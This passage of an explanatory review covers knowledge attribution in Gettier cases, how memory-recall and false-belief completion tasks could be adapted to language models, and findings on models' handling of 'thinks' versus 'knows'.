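The group returned to Gettier cases in *A Bayesian framework for knowledge attribution* (2015), using several stories and counting how often participants recalled "thought" as "knew" or a near synonym. The stories varied in the quality and type of the character's evidence, the stakes, and the surface details, but the group found a consistent pattern across them. This makes it less likely that the 2013 results depended on something specific to detectives.

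Their explanation is Bayesian, meaning that it treats attributing knowledge as a matter of weighing evidence by the rules of probability. They focus on the mistaken assumption that the character in a Gettier case makes along the way. Bayes's rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on a claim:

odds after the evidence = odds before × p(evidence if the claim is true) / p(evidence if it is false)

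A simplified example, which uses invented numbers and is not the group's own model, shows how a mistaken assumption can matter. Lena sees what looks like a gold coin in a shop's display case and concludes that the case contains a gold coin. Suppose that one display case in five contains a gold coin, so the odds before she looks are 1 to 4. She would see a gold-coloured coin with probability 0.8 if the case contained a gold coin, and 0.05 if it did not. Seeing one therefore multiplies the odds by 16, which makes them 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%, so her belief is well supported.

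The story then reveals that the coin Lena saw is a brass copy, and that a real gold coin is hidden under a cloth at the back. Lena is right, but the reader now knows that the copy would have looked the same with or without the hidden coin. That makes the two probabilities equal, so what she saw leaves the odds at 1 to 4 and doesn't support her belief.

Suppose that Lena saw a real gold coin in the evening, and during the night a thief swapped it for a less valuable gold coin so that nobody would notice the theft. In the morning she still believes that there is a gold coin in the case, but she wrongly assumes that it is the same one. The thief left a gold coin because there was one before. If thieves manage this nine times out of ten, what Lena saw still makes it 90% likely that there is a gold coin in the case in the morning, so her belief keeps most of its support even after her mistake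 is corrected.

In both of the group's first two experiments, participants attributed knowledge when someone had intentionally replaced the evidence, but not in Gettier cases involving counterfeit objects. In the third experiment, the replacement was accidental, and participants falsely recalled "knew" more often than in similar stories about false beliefs. The group took this as evidence against an account based only on luck, under which someone who is right by accident does not have knowledge.

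The counterfeit stories matter most for whether the task measures knowledge attribution. Their characters had true beliefs, so readers who responded only to whether a character was right should have falsely recalled "knew" as often as they do for ordinary knowledge, but they did so less often. The accidental-replacement stories do not count against that simpler explanation, because readers who responded only to truth would also falsely recall "knew" more often after these stories than after false-belief stories. This difference also doesn't show whether people regard accidental replacement as full knowledge or as something in between.

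These results are closer to Starmans and Friedman's position than to that of Nagel and her colleagues. In both kinds of study, participants attributed knowledge in cases of intentional replacement, such as Peter's watch, but not in cases involving a counterfeit object, which is a natural example of apparent evidence. The agreement is valuable because a biased survey question could not have affected the memory task. The confirmation is incomplete, however, because readers who recall "knew" more often after a replacement than after a counterfeit might still, if asked, attribute less knowledge to Peter than to someone whose watch nobody had touched.

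Turri reviewed this research in *Knowledge judgments in "Gettier" cases* and likewise concludes that some cases called "Gettier" cases are obvious examples of knowledge and others of ignorance. Results from cases about burglars or counterfeit coins may therefore not apply to Nora's stopped watch.

### Where the word "knew" comes from

A reader who fills in the blank with "knew" may have added the word to their memory of the story while reading, or may have forgotten the original verb and chosen one that seemed to fit. The task does not distinguish these two possibilities. Horne called it an "implicit measure" of how well a situation fits a concept, a description that is easier to defend if the word enters memory during reading, without a deliberate decision.

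Plausibility affects memory for text. Corbett and Dosher found in 1978 that "knife" was a better cue than "razor blade" for recalling a sentence about a teacher cutting steak with a razor blade. Readers presumably had not stored the sentence as one about a knife, since it named a different tool. The word helped because people normally cut steak with knives. Andrews builds a general theory on this kind of inference in *A Bayesian Model of Memory for Text*. In this theory, readers use background knowledge to infer the pattern behind a text, and later use that pattern to infer which words it contained.

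Other experiments suggest that a concept can become active while someone reads without being stored in memory as part of the text. A reader might briefly think of the detective as knowing, not store that thought, and later choose "knew" based on what they remember of the story.

Gentner's finding about order is some evidence that guessing doesn't explain the whole effect. A listener who guesses only at the test has the same information whichever part of the story came first. If order changes the strength of the effect, some of it probably arises as people take in the passage. But her stories were about actions such as giving and paying, and the finding may not extend to "thought" and "knew". An experimenter could check by revealing the detective's evidence before the "thought" sentence in one version of the story and after it in another.

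Another check would be to replace the verb with a blank and have people who had never seen the original fill it in. If they wrote "knew" in the same pattern, the result could occur without any memory of the sentence. The task would still be indirect, but it would measure which verb people find suitable. The claim that they had stored the detective as knowing would need other evidence. The distinction between memory and verb choice matters for language models because they can complete a sentence without having forgotten anything.

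A verb can also seem suitable for reasons that have little to do with the character's knowledge. A story about a counterfeit contains words such as "fake", which may bring "thought" to mind because they often occur with it. Using the same vocabulary in every version of a story would reduce this problem. Among near synonyms of "knew", "realised" is also factive, but "was sure" describes only the strength of a belief. If scorers accept expressions like "was sure", the measure partly reflects how confident the character seems.

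Protagonist projection could have a similar effect. Novels and crime stories often describe events as a character sees them, and a detective with strong evidence might well say "I knew it". Some readers may write "knew" from the detective's point of view without agreeing that the detective knew. This could account for part of the 23% after false beliefs, and part of the gap in Experiment 1 if the better evidence made the detective seem more certain. It explains less of Experiment 2 because, if the detective has the same evidence in the true and false versions, the case looks the same to the detective in both. The difference in recall must then come from something that the reader knows and the detective does not.

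The comparison of true and false beliefs is therefore the best-supported part of the human evidence. The finding that counterfeits reduce false recall matters more for separating knowledge from true belief, but it comes from the group that adapted the task. A web search found no independent replication of either study. A replication would address most of these doubts if it included counterfeit, replacement and stopped-watch stories, a story with a true but unjustified belief, and a group that fills in the blank without reading the original sentence.

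## Adapting the recall task to language models

Web searches found no published study that gives language models the "thought"/"knew" recall task, so an adapted version is only a proposal. Researchers have tried other human memory tasks on models, though, and the results suggest how an adapted version would need to work.

The main obstacle is that a model can usually copy the verb from the sentence about the detective. Powell and colleagues' readers had begun to forget the story's exact wording when they saw the blank, but a language model normally still has the whole story in its context, the text it can use when it computes the next token. If a model answers "thought" every time, its answers would not reveal whether it treats the detective as knowing in one story and not in another.

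In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with 50 people on ten memory tasks. People could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model repeated sequences of up to twenty without error. Models were also close to perfect at retelling a short story. Telling the models to imitate a person with limited memory made little difference on most tasks. The exception was story retelling, where many models' scores moved closer to people's. But those scores measured how closely a retelling matched the original's overall meaning, so a retelling with "knew" in place of "thought" would probably have scored almost the same.

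### False memories of word lists

The best-known test of false memory uses lists of related words. People study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream" and later often say, wrongly, that it included "sleep". The missing word, called a lure, is like "knew" in the recall task because the material suggests it without containing it. Researchers also ask about unrelated words to measure how readily people say yes to any word.

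de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six open-weight models 12 such lists and then asked whether particular words had appeared. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eight lists with 120 words in total. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted a word. The figure for people comes from earlier research with the lists that de Langis and colleagues used.

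| | Lures accepted | Unrelated words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2 7B accepted nearly a third of the lures, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so it showed no human-like false memory. Gemma 2 9B did show some. Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's errors as consistent with the human effect. It accepted lures more often than unrelated words, but only by six percentage points, and two smaller open-weight models in their study rejected every lure. In all three model families that de Langis and colleagues tested, the larger model made almost no mistakes. These models are now old, and a current model with the list in its context would probably make even fewer.

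### Errors when many facts compete

Models make more errors when the context contains many overlapping facts. In people, this is called the fan effect. The more facts someone has learned about a thing, the harder it is to recognise any one of them. For example, someone who has learned that the doctor is in the park, the bank and the school takes longer to confirm the first fact than someone who has learned only that one.

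Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of made-up object and location names in pairs, with each name paired with between one and 20 others. They then asked whether particular pairs had been on the list. Half of the test pairs had been, and the rest combined an object and a location that had both appeared, but never together. The model recognised 97.0% of real pairs when each name had one partner and 98.8% when each had 20. The share of false pairs it accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%.

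For false pairs, the average log odds of "yes" against "no" also rose, from about −4.7, a confident no, to about zero, where both answers are equally likely. The number of partners and the position in the test both had an influence. As questions and answers accumulated in the context, false acceptances rose from 12.7% in the first 280 questions to 64.9% in the last 280. A model can therefore have every fact available and still accept a pair it never saw.

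A recall task could exploit this by giving the model hundreds of short stories, some with "thought" and some with "knew", before asking about one sentence. If Nora's story used "thought", then "Nora knew" would resemble a false pair, because the model would have seen both "Nora" and "knew", but not together. It is an open question whether falsely recalling "knew" would depend on what Nora knows.

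Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, found a limit to these effects. They gave models a list of birds, for example, and compared the probabilities of "present" and "absent" when asking about one bird. When the bird was not on the list, two models, Mistral and SOLAR, gave "absent" a lower probability for typical birds than for unusual ones, while four other models showed no significant effect. The pattern in Mistral and SOLAR disappeared when the bird was on the list. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the model could then look the bird up, which left no uncertainty for typicality to influence. A model could look up "thought" just as easily in a single short story about Nora.

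### When a model loses the exact words

Some recent models, called hybrids, store the context in two ways, so researchers can remove the exact record and keep a rougher one. Attention keeps a separate entry for every token, while the recurrent state compresses everything so far into a summary of fixed size. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had hybrid models read a text, deleted one of the two records and then asked a question (*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*).

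Qwen3.5-4B accepted none of the lures from 100 word lists when it had both its attention record and its recurrent state, or the attention record alone. With only the recurrent state, it accepted 87% of the lures, 10% of unrelated words and 98% of the words on the lists. The recurrent state had apparently stored the subject of each list but not which words were on it.

Results from other hybrid models were less clear. With only the recurrent state, Falcon-H1-3B accepted 45% of lures and almost no unrelated words. The much larger Qwen3.5-27B accepted 29% of lures but also recognised only 48% of the listed words, so it had lost more than the exact wording. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that deleting a record puts a model in an unnatural condition, which could itself cause some errors. To address this, another experiment combined records from two different texts instead of deleting one,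 but it tested fact retrieval and the language of the answer, not false memory.

A similar deletion would be the most direct way to make a model lose the word "thought" while keeping some of the story. The question would have to be simple, because with only the recurrent state, the smaller models could never report the value stored under a given key in a short dictionary, so they might also fail to produce the missing verb. A researcher could instead ask whether the sentence about Nora contained the word "knew" and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

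For the recall task to work, a model that forgets the exact words must still remember the story. In *Memory GAPS*, Chauvet (2024) gave a small Mistral model 48 words to remember. When the list and the question were in the same prompt, the model recognised every listed word and accepted no others. When the list came at the start of a chat and the questions followed, it accepted 46% of listed words, 47% of associated words, 50% of rhyming words and 41% of unrelated ones. When asked for the words by position, it gave words from some other list, in one session all fruits. It behaved much as if it had never seen the list. A model that had lost the story in this way would choose the same verb in the recall task whatever had happened to Nora.

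A model can make errors at the same rate as people without remembering as they do. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) studied a model that represents each word as 1,024 numbers, with similar words close together. It counted a word as remembered if it was close enough to the words on a list, and set the cut-off so that no unrelated word passed. Across 24 published lists, 58.3% of lures passed, compared with about 55% for people. But the model only measured similarity in meaning, and it had nothing to forget. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) reports the same 58.3% for a database that works this way, but 0% for language models, which can reason explicitly and check an exact record. "Knew" and "thought" are also similar in meaning, so a system that only measures similarity could confuse them after any story.

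### Four versions of the task

A researcher could adapt the recall task in four ways, which differ in what the model has available when it fills the blank.

| Version | What the model has available | What a difference between stories would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Text present | The whole story, including "thought" | How strongly the situation favours "knew" despite the chance to copy |
| Word never shown | The story without the verb | Which verb the model predicts for the situation |
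| Summary first | Only the model's own summary | What the summary preserved, and which verb fits it |
| Story learned in training | No text, only what training changed in the model | How the model stored the story, and what it guesses where it stored little |

With the text present, the model reads the full story and then sees the "thought" sentence again with a blank. The blank must come at the end because a standard language model predicts each word only from the text before it, so it couldn't use later revelations to fill a blank in the middle of the story. The model will nearly always answer "thought", so the researcher has to compare probabilities. The model should also answer without writing out its reasoning first, since it could use that reasoning to look up the sentence.

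The researcher can make copying impossible by leaving the verb out of the story and asking the model to supply it. The right comparison is then with people who fill in the same blank without having read the original, not with Powell and colleagues' readers. The model's choice of verb also depends on how people write stories. A narrator who says that Nora "thought" it was three is often hinting that she was wrong. If she was right, the narrator may not mention her belief, or may say that she "saw" it was three. A model could learn these habits without distinguishing knowledge from lucky true belief.

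In the summary version, the model first summarizes the story. The researcher then starts a new conversation that contains only the summary and the sentence with the blank. Wang and colleagues built a system that could serve as a template: it stores at most four short notes about a text and later answers from the notes alone. This brought many scores closer to people's, but the system still made different errors. When people got one digit of a sequence wrong, they also got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 94% for the system, which often left off the end of a sequence. Notes about Nora might likewise preserve "thought" exactly or omit her belief completely.

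The researcher should therefore record the verb in the summary as well as the final answer. If the model writes in the summary that Nora "knew" it was three, it changed the verb while condensing the story, which is the closest counterpart to a reader's error. If it writes only that her watch was right and she left for the station, its final answer just fills in a blank using a shorter text.

The instructions for the language-model version should not mention people or forgetting. A model told to retell a story like a forgetful reader might write "knew" because it predicts that a person would. *Towards a psychology of machines* (Ulakci, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Gemini could predict how well people would remember an ambiguous sentence after a sentence that fitted it or one that did not. The models only rated the sentences and did not have to remember them.

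In the training version, the researcher trains an open-weight model further on the stories and later tests it without showing it the text. Models can memorise their training data (introduction to *The First Workshop on Large Language Model Memorization (L2M2)*, 2025), so with enough repetition the model would reproduce "thought" word for word. With too little, it would be unable to recall Nora. The test is useful between these extremes, when the model can answer questions about what happened but cannot recite the sentences. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark that asks models to list all the information they hold on a topic and checks whether they recall too much or too little. A similar check could show whether the model had lost parts of a story or mixed it up with another.

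This version comes closest to testing long-term memory, but it also takes the most computation, because the researcher must train separate copies of the model on different versions of each story. Using famous novels already in the training data would take less, but the results would be much harder to interpret, because the training data also includes reviews and summaries of those novels. A model that recalls "knew" may be accurately remembering one of those.

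Recall with the text present and blank-filling are both easy to run, and it would make sense to use the same stories for both. If the situation affects the verb in blank-filling but not in recall, copying is probably hiding the effect in recall. If it affects the verb in neither task, the model may not be sensitive to the difference, or the stories may not make the difference clear enough.

### A worked example

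Suppose a researcher uses the text-present version with two stories about Nora. In one, her watch works and it is three o'clock. In the other, her watch stopped at three and it is now twenty past three. Both stories say that Nora "thought" it was three. The probabilities below are invented.

| | P(knew) | P(thought) | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified true belief | 0.06 | 0.80 | −2.59 |
| False belief | 0.01 | 0.88 | −4.48 |

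The log odds here use natural logarithms, so the first value is ln(0.06 / 0.80). The difference between the stories is

−2.59 − (−4.48) = 1.89

and e^1.89 is about 6.6. The odds of "knew" against "thought" are therefore 6.6 times as high when Nora has a justified true belief. With base-2 logarithms, which Rivière and colleagues use, the difference would be 2.72, but the odds ratio would still be 6.6.

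The model would give "knew" some probability whatever Nora's watch showed, so the 6% in the first story is not by itself evidence that the model attributes knowledge. The false-belief story gives an estimate of that baseline probability.

Subtracting one story's log odds from the other's removes any influence that multiplies the odds by the same amount in both stories. For example, a different instruction might triple the odds of "knew" in both. Both probabilities of "knew" would rise, but the ratio between the odds would remain 6.6. Subtraction does not remove an influence present in only one story, such as the word "stopped".

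The ratio should also be interpreted carefully, because probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0001 could produce a similar one even though the model would almost never write "knew" in either case. A researcher would need to find the difference across many stories before drawing a conclusion. For readers in Powell and colleagues' second experiment, the odds ratio between justified true and false beliefs was about 2.4. The invented model's higher ratio doesn't show that it is more sensitive than people, because the human ratio comes from counts of readers who have partly forgotten a sentence, while the model's comes from probabilities calculated with the sentence still in its input.

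Separating knowledge from true belief requires a third story, in which the watch stopped at three and it happens to be three. If the model gave "knew" a probability of 0.02 and "thought" 0.86, the log odds would be −3.76, closer to the value for the false-belief story than to the value for ordinary knowledge. A value near −2.59 would suggest that the model was responding only to whether she was right.

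### Controls

A researcher could keep the vocabulary the same by putting a stopped watch in every version of a story, on Nora's wrist in one and in a drawer in another. A second blank, about someone else, gives a further check. If the story also says that Nora's brother thought it would rain, whether she is wearing the stopped watch should not affect the verb for him. If "knew" becomes more likely for both of them, the story has probably made the word more likely in general.

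The sentence around the blank also affects the probability of each verb. After "Nora", the probability of "thought" includes continuations such as "thought about her train", which have nothing to do with the time. Showing the model the whole sentence with a gap before asking for the missing word avoids this. The grammar of some sentences favours one verb. For example, "It was three, and Nora ___ it" allows "knew" but hardly "thought".

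Instructions need the same care, because their wording and format can change the results. de Langis and colleagues gave each task in 30 variations of wording and format. When Qwen2 7B or Llama 3.1 8B led the other by at least ten percentage points under one variation, there was a 16% chance that the other would lead by at least that much under another. A recall effect that appears with only one form of the instructions would be weak evidence that a model attributes knowledge or belief.

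Gentner's stories about giving and paying would make a good positive control, a test where the researcher already has reason to expect an effect. If mentioning a debt in the story does not raise a model's odds of "paid" against "gave", the method probably cannot detect semantic integration in that model, and a failure to find an effect for "knew" would mean little. If the debt does raise the odds of "paid" but Nora's evidence does not affect "knew", the failure is more informative. Success with "paid" still wouldn't guarantee that the method works for "knew", because "owed" and "paid" often occur together and a model could use that association alone.

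At least one Gettier story should be written after the model's training ended and kept offline until the test, so that the model cannot repeat a textbook verdict. The story could use a less familiar kind of luck than a clock or thermometer that happens to be right. People would need to read the same story for comparison. Publishing the story could put it in the training data of later models, so each new study would need a new one.

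## Word probabilities in stories about what characters know

Researchers have already given dozens of language models one indirect test, a written version of the false-belief task that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised for children in the early 1980s. In their story, Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and she moves it to a green one while he is at the playground. Wimmer and Perner then asked the children where Maxi would look for it. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the children aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

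### A story with two endings

The version for language models has no question. One story, shortened and slightly reworded, goes like this:

> John finishes reading, drops his book in a box and takes a sweater from a basket. He goes to the kitchen for a snack. While he is out, Anna comes in and moves the book to the basket. John returns and wants to read some more.

The last sentence is unfinished and comes in two forms:

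- John thinks the book is in the...
- John looks for the book in the...

The right word is "box" for both. In a second version, John watches Anna move the book before he goes to the kitchen, and the right word is "basket". He leaves the room in both versions, so his absence alone doesn't determine the right word.

The score is the log odds of "box" against "basket". Other research supports scoring the last word this way. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) found that the probability of a single word depended strongly on whether the preceding context made it plausible, and that this pattern matched people's judgments. The probability of a whole sentence depended less on context.

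Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote 12 such stories for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, each in 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. The versions differ in what the character saw, in the ending, and in which place the text mentions first and last. Every passage mentions both places twice, so a model can't do well just by choosing the place mentioned last.

OpenAI's GPT-3 favoured the right place in 74.5% of passages, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also recruited 1,156 people online, who each read one passage and filled in the last word. The 613 people kept for the analysis were right 82.7% of the time.

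Most of the others had wrongly answered a check question about where the object was at the start or end of the story. If the researchers had kept everyone who completed the sentence with one of the two places, human accuracy would have been 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The exclusions were reasonable, because three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, which suggests that those people had not read the story properly. But they mean that the human lead over GPT-3 applies only to attentive readers.

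### Results from 41 models

In their 2026 study, Trott and colleagues gave the same passages to 41 open-weight models from five families and compared the results with the answers of the same 613 people. In 14 of the models, the log odds reliably depended on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 13B from the Allen Institute for AI, reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3, while the average was 56.4%.

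Larger models generally did better, with accuracy rising about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters. What the character had seen shifted all seven models' word probabilities in the right direction, but the shift didn't always produce a right answer. Their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%.

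When Trott and colleagues rephrased the passages as direct questions for the 21 instruction-tuned models, average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve. At least for these models, the indirect method did not underestimate their ability by much.

### Can word statistics explain the human answers?

Trott and colleagues also asked whether people's answers could come from patterns of word use alone. Perhaps people have read and heard enough sentences that "box" sounds more likely to them than "basket" after a story in which John was out of the room. If so, a good enough estimate of word probabilities should predict their answers without any information about what John saw.

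For each language model, the researchers built a statistical model that predicted people's answers from the language model's log odds, the ending and the order in which the passage mentioned the places. They then added whether the character had seen the move. This improved the predictions for every language model, including the seven larger ones, so the log odds did not fully account for how that fact affected people's answers. In the researchers' terms, no model "explained away" the human effect.

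This result depends on how well the models estimate word statistics. The best model's log odds explained 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages, and a better model might explain more. Some of the remaining variation may be noise, since the 613 people were divided among 192 passages, which gives only about three readers for each.

Even if a model fully predicted people's answers, people could still be reaching those answers by some means other than word statistics. GPT-3 was also trained on more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard, so a child could hardly learn from that many.

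### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

The comparison between the two endings is the most relevant to knowledge and belief. People were more likely to answer "box", the book's original location, when the sentence said that John "thinks" than when it said what he did. This happened whether or not he had seen the move. Most models had the same bias, which had already appeared in GPT-3 in the 2022 study.

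For people, "thinks" multiplied the odds of choosing the original place by about 2.8. This effect was near the middle of the models' effects, at the 49th percentile. The effect of what the character had seen, however, was larger in people than in any of the models.

One explanation is what linguists call an anti-presupposition. A speaker who says "John thinks the book is in the basket" could have used the factive verb "knows", which presupposes that the book is there. The listener may infer that the speaker was unwilling to presuppose this. In ordinary conversation, the speaker might be unsure where the book is, but the narrator of these stories has already told the reader where it is. The remaining explanation for "thinks" is that John is wrong, which points to the box.

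Trott and colleagues suggest that a model could learn this from text. If writers often use "thinks" for doubtful or false claims, a model can learn to associate the verb with mistakes. To work out what John believes, a model has to keep track of who was in the room when the book moved, which may be harder to learn from text. This difference would explain why models matched people on the effect of the verb but not on the effect of what John saw. It doesn't show that people learned the meaning of "thinks" in the same way.

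Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models on the same 192 passages and found that "thinks" raised accuracy when the character had missed the move and lowered it when he had watched it. The table gives the percentage of passages in which each model favoured the original place, based on their accuracy figures for OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining. A model that was always correct would favour the original place in 100% of passages when the character missed the move and 0% when he watched it.

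| Model | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", watched the move | Action, missed the move | Action, watched the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

When the ending used "thinks", the 13B model correctly chose the original place for 94% of the misinformed characters, but it also chose that place for 81% of the characters who had watched the move. The 94% alone therefore overstates how well it attributes false beliefs. What the character saw made a difference of only 13 percentage points, compared with 44 points when the ending described an action and didn't mention belief. GPT-3 was also more sensitive to what the character had seen with the action ending. For these larger models, the action ending is more informative about whether the model is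 tracking a belief.

The action ending could also have contributed to the gap between the two. In the original passages, the character "goes to get the book from the...", and people can only get a book from where it is, so the wording may push readers and models towards the basket. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 13B model usually chose the wrong place after "thinks" even when the character had watched the move.

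The model might also have learned a formula from the many published false-belief stories, in which someone moves an object and the answer is usually the object's original location. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data and did not find these particular passages, but the plot is common. A researcher could distinguish the effect of the formula from that of the verb's meaning by using "thinks" in stories where nobody moves anything.

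### A "think vector"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also changed the internal activity of an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B to see whether its answers would change. For pairs of passages that differed only in the ending, they recorded the model's activity at the last word and subtracted one set of values from the other. They called the difference a "think vector" and added it to the model's activity as it processed a story they had not used to calculate the vector.

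Adding the vector to passages with the action ending made the model more accurate when the character had missed the move and less accurate when he had watched it. Subtracting it did the opposite. In both cases, the vector changed the answers in the same direction as the word "thinks" would have.

This shows that the internal difference between the endings affects the model's answer, but not that the model represents belief internally, because "thinks the book is in the" and "goes to get the book from the" also differ in grammar and prepositions. A vector calculated from "thinks" and "knows" in otherwise identical sentences would be better evidence.

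### How the behaviour develops in training

Rivière and colleagues tested models at many points during pretraining to see when they began to pass. They used three sizes of OLMo 2, trained on four to five trillion tokens, and several models from Pythia, an older family trained on about 300 billion. The Pythia models stayed at chance whatever their size, and so did the smallest OLMo 2. Only the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 improved, and they did so late in pretraining. Passing apparently required both enough parameters and enough training text.

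Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B scored above 80% on a broad grammar test within 25 billion training tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief task.

Near the end of the first stage of pretraining, the 13B model suddenly got worse at sentences with "thinks" about characters who had watched the move. At about the same time, it suddenly got better at action sentences about characters who had missed it. The model had learned something about what the characters saw, as well as a misleading association with "thinks". Simply favouring the original place would explain both changes, but it would also have made the model worse at action sentences about characters who had watched the move, and the model still answered 90% of those correctly at the end of pretraining. Later training on example answers and human preferences improved its accuracy on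 action sentences about misinformed characters but did not remove the effect of "thinks".

Rivière and colleagues then tested the models on the other character's beliefs. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. Marta always knows where the wine is, because she put it there. But OLMo 2 13B tended to favour "garage" after "Marta thinks the wine is in the". The only other model to make this mistake was the smallest Pythia, which has 14 million parameters.

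The anti-presupposition could explain this, since "thinks" is an odd word to use about someone who obviously knows. But it can't explain why the model was also more likely to choose the garage for Marta when *David* had missed the move, even though what David saw doesn't affect what Marta knows. The model had partly confused one character's information with the other's. In the recall task, a second blank about Nora's brother would detect this kind of error.

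The model usually gave the right answer about where the object began, where it ended up and who had moved it. But it could not reliably complete a sentence about who had first put the object in its original place, and tended to name the character who moved it later. So it could predict that David would look in the garage, but could not reliably report that David had put the wine there. A human reader who did this would seem very confused. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned several overlapping habits, each useful in some stories, rather than one general ability to work out what people believe.

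### Other tests of factive verbs

None of these studies replaced "thinks" with "knows", the obvious way to test the anti-presupposition. After a story in which John watched the move, "John knows the book is in the" should lead to "basket" more often than the same sentence with "thinks". After a story in which he missed it, neither place fits, because John doesn't know that the book is in the basket and nobody can know that it is in the box when it is no longer there. Completing the sentence with "basket" would fit the factivity of the verb but not what John saw, while "box" would fit what he saw but not the verb.

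Earlier research on factivity mostly tested whether a model can tell which parts of a sentence the writer presents as fact. *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021) found that Google's language model BERT often relied on the verb where people also used the context. For example, people took "He decided that he must leave no stone unturned" to mean that he would search everywhere, and gave it a factuality rating of 2.5. They rated "Poirot decided that Miss Howard must be kept in the dark" at only 0.5, because Poirot's decision did not settle what other people would do. BERT reversed the order, predicting 0.43 for the first sentence and 1.49 for the second.

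*Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity* (2022) mentions earlier findings that the clause after "know" is not always true in real text, although the verb's definition suggests it should be. A model trained on such text would therefore learn that "know" usually, but not always, goes with true claims.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how the framing of a false claim affects whether a model accepts it. They presented false claims in 19 kinds of wording to 18 open-weight models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, then asked the models whether the claim was true and whether the correct fact was true. Reports of someone's belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London", were among the least persuasive wordings, while commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive.

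This is roughly what one would expect if models respond to factivity, because "remember that" presupposes the claim and "believes" does not. But the sentences also differ in that one is a command from the user and the other reports the opinion of a brother who may know nothing about France. "My brother knows the capital of France is London" would be a closer comparison to the "believes" sentence. The experiment measured whether the model itself accepted the claim, not whether it treated the brother as knowing it.

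Direct tests have left the same gap. Nguyen and Salim used 18 expressions in their questions about users' beliefs, including "think", "believe" and "suppose", but not "know". *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) gives an example of a model confusing "know" with "believe". Told that Sara believes everything Galileo says, the model concluded that she knew that Mars rotates on its axis, though the text supported only that she believed it. This is a single hand-picked example from an older model, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

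### Stronger models

The open-weight models in these studies are small compared with the leading companies' current systems, which do much better on simple false-belief stories. In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI models judged how likely a misinformed character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container where the character believed the object was and 0% to the one that held it. Human adults in an earlier study were less consistent. Knowing where the object was made them rate the character as more likely to look there, even though the character did not know its location.

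More complicated stories still cause errors. For *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), You, Wang and colleagues wrote stories involving deception, misperception and delayed news, and asked open-ended questions about them. On questions about what one character believes, GPT-6 Sol was right 92.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 69.5%. On questions with four layers of belief, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, their accuracy fell to 32.5% and 16.0%. People who could not reread the stories also did badly, scoring 33.3% overall.

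You et al. designed these questions so that each layer depended on a different event in the story. In one older test with four-layer questions, 85% of the correct answers matched either the answer to a simpler question or the object's actual location, so a model could have got them right without following all four layers.

Both studies of stronger models asked direct questions, and neither compared "thinks" with an action or with "knows", so it is unknown whether "thinks" still biases the leading models towards attributing mistakes. The evidence from smaller models is mixed. Larger models showed a stronger bias in Trott and colleagues' sample. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' sample, instruction tuning reduced the bias, but training for reasoning increased it.

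### Knowledge and lucky true belief

False-belief stories can't be used to test whether a model distinguishes knowledge from lucky true belief, because adding luck to the stories would not change the right answers. If Anna moved the book to the basket while John was out and then put it back in the box, some readers would say that he no longer knows where it is. But "box" would still be the right word for both endings, as it would if nobody had touched the book.

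*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) used stories in which the contents of a container change and then change back. But it grouped these with stories in which nothing changed and compared the combined group with false-belief stories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of luck.

A researcher could instead state the place and leave out the verb, as in the adapted recall task. If "knows" became less likely relative to "thinks" after Anna moved the book and put it back, the model would be responding to something other than whether John was right. A control story in which Anna moves and returns a different object would keep the vocabulary similar.

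## Priming, association and response time

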